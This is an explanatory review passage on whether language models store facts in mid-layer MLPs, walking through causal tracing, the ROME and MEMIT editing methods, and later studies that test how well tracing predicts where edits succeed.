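# Are facts in language models stored in mid-layer MLPs? Causal tracing, ROME and the evidence since

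## What is the claim about mid-layer MLPs, and what did causal tracing find?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model will usually continue with "Seattle". What the model learned about the Space Needle is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a database. Even a small model such as GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, and researchers have asked whether a single fact occupies an identifiable part of the network. The answer would help anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact, delete a private one, or understand how a model produced its output.

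The best-known answer comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They proposed that GPT models recall facts about a subject in their middle-layer MLP modules while processing the last token of the subject's name.

### Facts, layers and MLPs

Researchers in this area represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They give the model a prompt containing the subject and relation, then measure the probability it assigns to the object as the next token. A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments. "Needle" becomes two tokens, "Need" and "le", so the last subject token in this example is "le".

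GPT is a transformer, a network built as a stack of similar layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each token has a vector, its hidden state, and every layer updates that vector by adding two things to it. For one token at layer l:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The term a(l) is the output of the layer's attention, which in GPT moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The term m(l) is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward module), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

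The MLP itself consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

m(l) = W_proj · σ( W_fc · γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) )

where γ rescales the incoming vector. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues suggested reading this as a key-value memory. Each neuron between the two matrices responds to a certain kind of input, its key, and when it is active the second matrix adds a corresponding vector, its value, to the output. On this reading, an input that encodes "Space Needle" could bring out a vector that encodes "Seattle". Meng and colleagues adopted a variant in which the key is the whole pattern of activity across the neurons, where Geva's group had looked at neurons one by one.

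### The hypothesis

Meng and colleagues claim that a language model recalls a fact in its MLP modules, at specific middle layers, and at the last token of the subject. In their account, each mid-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs some memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up over several layers. Attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the answer appears.

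A token cannot draw on words to its right. When a prompt starts with the subject, the hidden state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its architect. The MLPs there would have to retrieve properties of the Space Needle in general, before the relation can have any effect.

Meng and colleagues then conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLPs, based on an earlier finding that changing the order of transformer layers affects behavior very little. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) considered a similar idea ("many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do") and found it surprising, citing other work in which swapping layers badly damages a model. The conjecture is also in some tension with the word "localized", because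 if any middle layer could store a given fact, the layer that does so is an accident of training.

Locating a fact in a language model can mean several things, and much of the later dispute comes from confusing them. Representational localization means finding which activations carry information about the fact that someone could read out. Causal localization means finding which components the model's answer depends on. These can differ because a vector may contain information that the rest of the network never uses. Editable localization means finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Meng and colleagues' first method, causal tracing, intervenes on activations and so bears on the first two kinds of localization. Their second, an editing technique called ROME, bears on the third.

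### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter records every hidden state at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, enough to make the subject unrecognizable. The probability of "Seattle" then collapses. For a nearly identical prompt, Hase and colleagues show it falling from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third run, the experimenter starts from the same noisy input but overwrites the hidden state at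 one chosen token and layer with its clean value, then lets the rest of the computation continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, restoring that one state was enough to recover the fact.

Two quantities summarize the result:

Total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The total effect is the damage the noise does. The indirect effect is how much of that damage is undone by restoring one state. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives an indirect effect for each combination, and averaging these over many facts gives the average indirect effect.

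### What the map looked like

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise cut this to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the map stood out. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where restoring any clean state must help because the model predicts the answer from it. The other, which was a new finding, was at the last subject token. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, even though every other subject token was still noisy and several words of the prompt came after it.

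To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect. These figures come from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, about a fifth of the network. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module did almost nothing, a result reported only in the appendix.

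A further experiment, the severing test, gives better evidence for the role of MLPs. When a clean hidden state is restored at layer 5, for example, the later MLPs at that token process it, so its effect combines what the state already contained with what those MLPs added. Meng and colleagues separated the two by freezing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run and restoring the hidden state as before. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such pattern. So an early state identifies the subject but cannot produce the answer without the MLPs above it, whereas by the upper-middle layers the necessary processing at that token is mostly complete.

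Results for individual prompts also differ considerably from the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric", and "Madame" for Madame de Montesson's place of death. In some prompts, no token of the name was decisive. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, the strongest effects for many of them were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, on either side of the early-to-middle band where the average effects are strongest.

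### How much depends on the method

Causal tracing involves several choices that could have been made differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested three of them on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

The size of the mid-layer MLP peak in causal tracing depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Instead of adding noise, researchers can swap the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token under both kinds of corruption. They reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

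They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur with ordinary text, so its parts stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small must fill in a name from earlier in the sentence. Certain attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they attend almost equally to the correct name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Under a swap, they still work normally, with the two names exchanged.

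The weaker peak under swapping also has a less damaging explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark. Noise removes that information, so restoring a state after noise also restores the information that the subject is a landmark, or even that it is a recognizable name. If so, the taller peak under noise measures recall of the subject as a whole, while the lower peak under swapping measures something closer to recall of the single fact. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic problems they found that swaps gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

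The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues reported that with noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was too small for tracing to be informative. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than the original, a model can recover the right answer on its own. The early peak still remained when Meng and colleagues drew the noise from other distributions or also corrupted the token after the subject, which shows some robustness, but only across kinds of noise.

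The second choice is the metric. Meng and colleagues measured probability, while Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. The two can disagree because the same rise in raw score changes a probability near zero much less than one near the middle of the range. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. A ratio below one means that the middle tokens together had a larger effect than the last one, which weakens the third part of the hypothesis more than the first.

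Finally, the size of the peak depends on restoring several layers together. Under the original settings, restoring a window of MLPs gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, and single-layer restoration showed only a weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations. A block of clean layers may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them, or the layers may carry out a joint computation that none completes alone. Either way, the result is evidence about a band of layers and doesn't identify any single layer within it. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch between joint and separate effects in GPT-2 small on gender-bias data, so it is not limited to facts.

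### From activations to weights

Even if the peak is real, it is a finding about activations and does not by itself show that facts are stored in the weights of mid-layer MLPs.

If restoring an activation brings back the answer, that shows the activation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components that feed a third. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking one does no harm because the other takes over. If both are required, breaking one destroys the behavior, and restoring only one has no effect. The first case does occur in factual recall. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that most of the facts they studied in two 8-billion-parameter models had at least one alternative set of layers that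 could produce the answer.

Restoring an activation also restores the results of earlier computation. The clean hidden state at layer 15 depends on the fifteen clean layers below it, so its effect shows that the information is present by layer 15 but not which weights supplied it. The same limit applies to MLP outputs, because the MLP at layer 17 computed its clean output from a clean input that may already have encoded the city.

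The severing test gets around part of this problem by showing that an early clean state is of little use without the MLPs above it. But Hochman and colleagues list three possible roles for a layer that recall requires: it may extract the attribute from its weights, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can extract the attribute, or put an extracted attribute into a form that the rest of the network can read. Only the first role is storage. The frozen MLPs in the severing test also still add vectors computed from a garbled name, and these may cancel a clean signal as well as fail to support it.

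Hase and colleagues accept the tracing results and read them narrowly, as evidence about where representations carry factual information during a forward pass. That is a fair reading of the restoration experiments. The severing test also shows that the answer depends on MLP computation at the subject. This causally localizes the effect to a type of module and a broad range of layers, but neither experiment changes any weights.

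### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more visible in these models than in GPT-2. This difference later became a subject of dispute.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran the restoration and severing tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly completed facts. In the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs dominated, as expected. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention had a conspicuously large effect, and Choe and colleagues concluded that these models keep facts mainly in attention. Their severing test pointed the other way. For each type of module they severed the layers in which its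 effect was most concentrated and measured how far the average indirect effect fell:

| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues attributed the conflict to the severing test, arguing that information can flow around a blocked attention layer. In a knockout test, they instead set a module's output at the last subject token to zero across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Knocking out early attention sharply reduced that count in Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the results don't divide neatly by model family. Their appendix also describes attention and MLPs as jointly involved in the Qwen models.

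The results of all three tests are also consistent with attention storing no facts. Most subjects span several tokens, and early attention has to combine them at the last one before the network can identify the subject. Restoring that attention output restores the subject's identity, and later MLPs can then recall the fact. Once a clean hidden state contains the identity, severing attention has little effect. Knocking out attention from the start leaves the last token with only a fragment such as "le", which isn't enough to recall the fact. Choe and colleagues did not run an experiment that would distinguish between attention passing along the subject's name and attention storing the fact, so their results weaken the MLP hypothesis in Qwen less than their conclusion suggests.

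Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two ordinary models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order and let each token draw on words to its right as well as its left. In all four, the main early site was the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, with a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen and Dream. Dream is weak independent evidence because its developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, and it showed the same site but a much weaker effect. Among the facts each model predicted most confidently, the peak recovered 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 31% in LLaDA. The difference persisted when Park and Jo compared facts of equal confidence, and they infer that recall in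 diffusion models spreads over more layers and positions. Their tracing used the original recipe of strong noise and ten-layer windows, so the doubts about both apply here too, although a gradient-based measure and an MLP knockout identified the same region in the diffusion models.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has multiple smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether a single expert accounts for the effect of restoring such a layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for about half of the recovery. In Mixtral-8x7B, the most promising single expert did worse than the others active in its layer, and only the pair that the router had chosen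 stood out from comparison pairs. Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not test the early site at the subject in these models.

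## How does ROME rewrite a fact, and does its success show where the fact was stored?

Causal tracing does not change the model's weights. To test whether the weights of a mid-layer MLP can store a fact, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They reasoned that if the model then used the new fact in other wordings, without applying it to other subjects, this would support their account of how it stores facts. ROME inserts facts well, but a successful edit shows only that a matrix can hold a new fact. Later experiments suggest that this is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

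### The edit in three steps

ROME edits W, the second matrix of one MLP (W_proj in the formula above). In line with the key-value reading of MLPs, it treats W as a linear associative memory that maps a key k (the inner neurons' activity) to a stored value v (the MLP's output), so that Wk ≈ v.

ROME first finds the key k* for the subject. It generates 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts "Space Needle" after each, and records the neurons' activity at the last subject token. The average of these recordings is k*. ROME uses an average because the words before the name slightly change the activity, and the edit should work in any context.

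The second step is to find a value v* that yields the new object. Gradient descent searches for the vector z that minimizes

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o* | xⱼ + p; m = z) + KL( P(· | p′; m = z) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here m = z means that z replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token, o* is the new object ("Paris"), p is the factual prompt, and the xⱼ are the N random snippets. The first term rewards vectors that make the model answer "Paris". The second penalizes any change in how the model continues the prompt p′, "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This step optimizes only z and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

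The third step is to insert the pair. The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k* = v* exactly while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and those of V their values, this means minimizing ‖W′K − V‖² under that constraint, and the solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C = KKᵀ summarizes which directions the existing keys point in. The full set of keys isn't known, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited weights map k* exactly to v*.

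If W is already the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k* = v* with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, and substituting the update into the constraint gives Λ. The method gets its name because the change is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the subject's key is k* = (1,0), and the desired value is v* = (0,2). The current output for this key is (1,0), so the gap is (−1,2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1,2), and the new matrix has rows (0,0) and (2,1). It maps (1,0) to (0,2), as required.

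| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | (1,0) | (0,2) |
| (0,1), an unrelated subject | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0.8,0.6), a similar subject | (0.8,0.6) | (0,2.2) |

The unrelated key keeps its output because it has no overlap with k*. The similar key overlaps by 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of the change, even though the edit was meant for a different subject. In general, the output for any key k changes by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. In a real model C isn't the identity, and its inverse gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text. This reduces the spillover onto common keys but can't remove it for every subject that resembles the edited one.

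### How well the edits work

Existing benchmarks often tested changes that the model already found plausible, so Meng and colleagues built a harder one, CounterFact. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false object that the model initially rates as less likely. They scored edits in three ways:

- **Efficacy** is the share of cases in which the new object becomes more probable than the true one on the edited prompt.
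- **Generalization** is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar subjects, for which the original object is still correct, where that object remains the more probable of the two.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a method can't make up for failing at one by excelling at another. These are the results on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL:

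| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits made by ordinary fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but also changed the answers for most subjects similar to the edited one. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, mostly protected those subjects but often failed on paraphrases. ROME avoided both problems. The scores are lenient because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. With ROME, it was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after ROME and after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to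 rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the region that causal tracing had identified. They took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

The match is suggestive, but ROME's design could produce much of the peak in the middle layers at the last subject token, wherever the original fact was stored. A key taken at "Space" would also match the Space Shuttle, which hurts specificity, and a key taken after the subject depends on the prompt's wording, which hurts generalization. In the earliest layers, the model may not yet have combined the tokens of the name, and in the last layers, attention may already have copied the needed information to the end of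 the prompt.

### MEMIT: spreading the change over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its performance on GPT-J declined once the number of edits reached 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts in one batch, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They used the severing test to choose which layers to edit. In GPT-J, the gap between intact and frozen MLPs shrank after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8.

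For each fact, MEMIT first finds a target for the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8, again by gradient descent. It then works upward through the band. Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The editor recomputes the activations after each layer, because every change affects the layers above it. Within a layer, the update for the whole batch is

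Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is a scaled version of ROME's C that sets how strongly to protect old associations. ROME forces an exact match for its one fact, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new pairs together.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, with 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighborhood prompts. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.3 overall. On the larger GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 82.0.

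These results show that a band of MLPs can hold thousands of new associations that the rest of the network can use, but not that the old facts had the same layout. MEMIT divides every fact evenly across the same six layers because smaller weight changes tend to be more robust, and it includes no test of where the model stored the original.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had averaged each over many facts before comparing them. If the strength of tracing at a layer shows how much of a fact is stored there, then a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to overwrite there than a fact that traces elsewhere.

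They used ROME to edit each of the 652 CounterFact facts they had traced in GPT-J, at nine layers between the first and the last. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For tracing, they restored windows of five MLP layers and computed the share of the lost probability that came back.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default for this model, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, so facts with strong tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

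Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to measure the share of variance in rewrite scores (R²) that each factor explains. Using only the layer ROME edited as a predictor gave an R² of 0.947, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948.

If nearly every edit succeeds, the rewrite score hardly varies, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The 0.947 must come largely from the difference between the last layer, where editing fails, and all the others, where it works. The rewrite score alone would therefore be a poor test of whether tracing can distinguish a good layer from a slightly better one.

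Their checks on other metrics address most of this worry. Paraphrase scores varied far more, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variation, so tracing could have explained much of the rest. Adding tracing raised the figure to 30.3%. For an average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, the figure rose from 62.0% to 62.9%. Tracing does add a little information, but for most layers its relationship with the averaged score was slightly negative, whereas the storage account predicts a positive one.

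Hase and colleagues found the same result in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they measured tracing effects only at the last subject token. They also tested whether the result arose because most facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, adding tracing effects to the regression still raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

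The tracing measurements may also be noisy. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing assigned the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but if the traced layer generally varies this much, noise in tracing explains some of the missing correlation. Each fact could then still be stored in a particular place, but tracing would not be a reliable way to find it.

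### Four other ways to edit

Inserting a false fact might simply be the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the original task is to make the model say "Sweden". The variants were:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give whatever answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
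- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model answer "Spain" even though the subject is noisy, which closely imitates causal tracing.

They ran each variant with ROME, with MEMIT, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, with R² rising from 0.634 to 0.666 for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. Even there, it was better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

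With ROME, tracing added almost nothing for erasure (0.857 against 0.858). This is perhaps the most surprising result, since deleting a fact would seem to require finding it. But ROME erases a fact by writing a vector that makes the old answer less likely, which can work even when the weights that produced the answer are unchanged.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others. Every layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so a strong enough vector for "Paris" can outweigh several smaller contributions toward "Seattle" from any layer. ROME is well suited to this because its second step optimizes the vector for its effect on the whole network's final answer.

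Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an intervention on a few directions of an activation can change the output as if it had changed the intended feature, while actually working through a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model doesn't normally use. They connect this to rank-one editing and offer it as a possible explanation for the mismatch between editing and localization.

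Either mechanism would let ROME succeed at a layer that played no part in the original recall. However, after ROME writes a new property at the last subject token, the model uses it in wordings that the edit never included, so later components must be able to read the subject's properties from that position. This supports Meng and colleagues' claim that attention copies the retrieved information to the end of the prompt more than it supports their claim about which weights supply that information.

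Hase and colleagues still accept the tracing results for MLP outputs at the last subject token, and they note that ROME works better there than at other tokens. They object to using successful edits as extra evidence. If tracing and editing test different things, a successful edit can't confirm a conclusion drawn from tracing.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, which implies that an editor could write a fact to any of them. The flat rewrite scores fit that well. But the conjecture also requires rewriting success to be specific to the middle layers, and ROME worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, far outside the middle. Layers also differed in how well edits carried over to paraphrases, so they are not fully interchangeable. The conjecture also weakens the original argument, because if a fact can be written equally well where it isn't stored, a successful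 edit doesn't show where it is stored.

### The same problem with truthfulness

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clear case where editing seems to confirm a location but doesn't. Their experiment tests the same reasoning, but it concerns truthfulness and attention heads, so it is not direct evidence about facts and MLPs.

Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head in Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the 16 of 1,024 heads whose classifiers were most accurate, and found that adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, using the same kind of vector, and the selected heads did far better.

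They then replaced the fixed vectors with optimized ones. They searched for the best edit limited to a given set of heads, using a fine-tuning objective that favors true answers over false ones. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but so did editing random ones. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched that performance, and none of the five had a high classifier score. The selected heads kept a small advantage only on multiple-choice scores.

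So the apparent localization came from using a weak edit, which worked only where the classifiers had already found a usable direction. ROME's edits are also optimized, so they should likewise be compared with equally well-optimized edits elsewhere in the model. Hase and colleagues made that comparison across layers and found a similar result.

### Is tracing still useful for choosing a layer?

Even if tracing can't find the best layer for an individual fact, it might still find a good region for a whole model. Friedman and Song used it this way on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B in *Circuit-Diff* (2026). They chose layers 3 to 10, where the difference between severing the MLPs and severing attention was largest, and compared MEMIT's performance on eight candidate bands using the same 1,000 CounterFact records. This comparison can check whether tracing finds a workable region, but it can't overturn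 the fact-by-fact result, because each score is an average over all the records and the chosen band covers almost a third of the network. They list as a limitation that tracing doesn't reliably identify the best layer to edit.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer and found that using one fixed layer per model usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. With a revised version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, editing the fixed layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.987 on CounterFact, compared with 1.000 when the layer was chosen for each fact. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, the figures were 0.826 and 0.890. Editing the layer picked by causal tracing gave 0.689 on WikiBio, and editing one picked by a gradient-based method gave 0.748. Causal tracing was better than choosing a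 layer at random. The best layers varied much more between models than between datasets, which suggests that they depend more on how a model is built and trained than on where it stores a particular fact.

Some results are more favorable to tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits were better and more specific at the layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. Park and Jo found that edits to two diffusion models worked best at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, which overlapped with the traced region but did not match it exactly. They made their final choice of layers by measuring editing performance directly.

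## What do other studies find when they follow a fact through the network?

ROME tests what a model does after an edit to its weights. Other researchers have studied how unedited models recall facts, at scales from single neurons to sequences of layers. Most of their results support a central role for MLPs at the last subject token, but in earlier layers than Meng and colleagues proposed and with a larger contribution from other components.

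### Single neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), the year before ROME, that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

Their method, integrated gradients, raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and adds up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

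Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

When only one neuron varies, this integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would drop if that neuron were set to zero. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold for most wordings of the same fact.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to a similar number of highly active neurons changed it by less than 2%. The drop is partly expected, because the score used to select the neurons already measures what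 happens when a neuron falls to zero. When Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts by altering the neurons' output vectors, the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases.

Dai and colleagues' finding of neurons in the top layers is consistent with the mid-layer hypothesis. They looked only at the token where BERT fills in the answer, and causal tracing also found large effects in the last layers at the position of the answer.

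Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made words like "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included them. But it did the same to "scattered", which isn't strictly plural though it tends to appear with plural nouns. Suppression reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The neurons for grammar were in the same top layers as those for facts and were about as localized, so the method doesn't identify a special store for facts.

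Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to the reversed fact (symmetry) and to synonyms (synonymy). After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, over 96% of edits worked on the prompts used to make them, but far fewer passed the symmetry and synonymy tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

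That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The small effect of suppressing one or two neurons is evidence against storage in a few neurons, but not against storage spread over many of the 36,864 in BERT's MLPs. The failures of symmetry are what a key-value memory would produce. ROME writes "Rome" under the key for Canada, and a prompt that starts with "Rome" has a different key. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" can also have different keys. Ordinary training has a similar limitation, called the reversal curse, in which models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Whether a one-way association counts as "knowledge" doesn't affect where the model stores it. If a successful edit can't show where the original fact was stored, an edit that fails to generalize can't show it either.

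### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves from the subject to the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. In their account, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the right attribute.

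To see when information moves, they prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen words across nine neighboring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. Information can still leak between tokens in layers outside the blocked window, so the experiment shows that these connections matter but doesn't rule out other routes.

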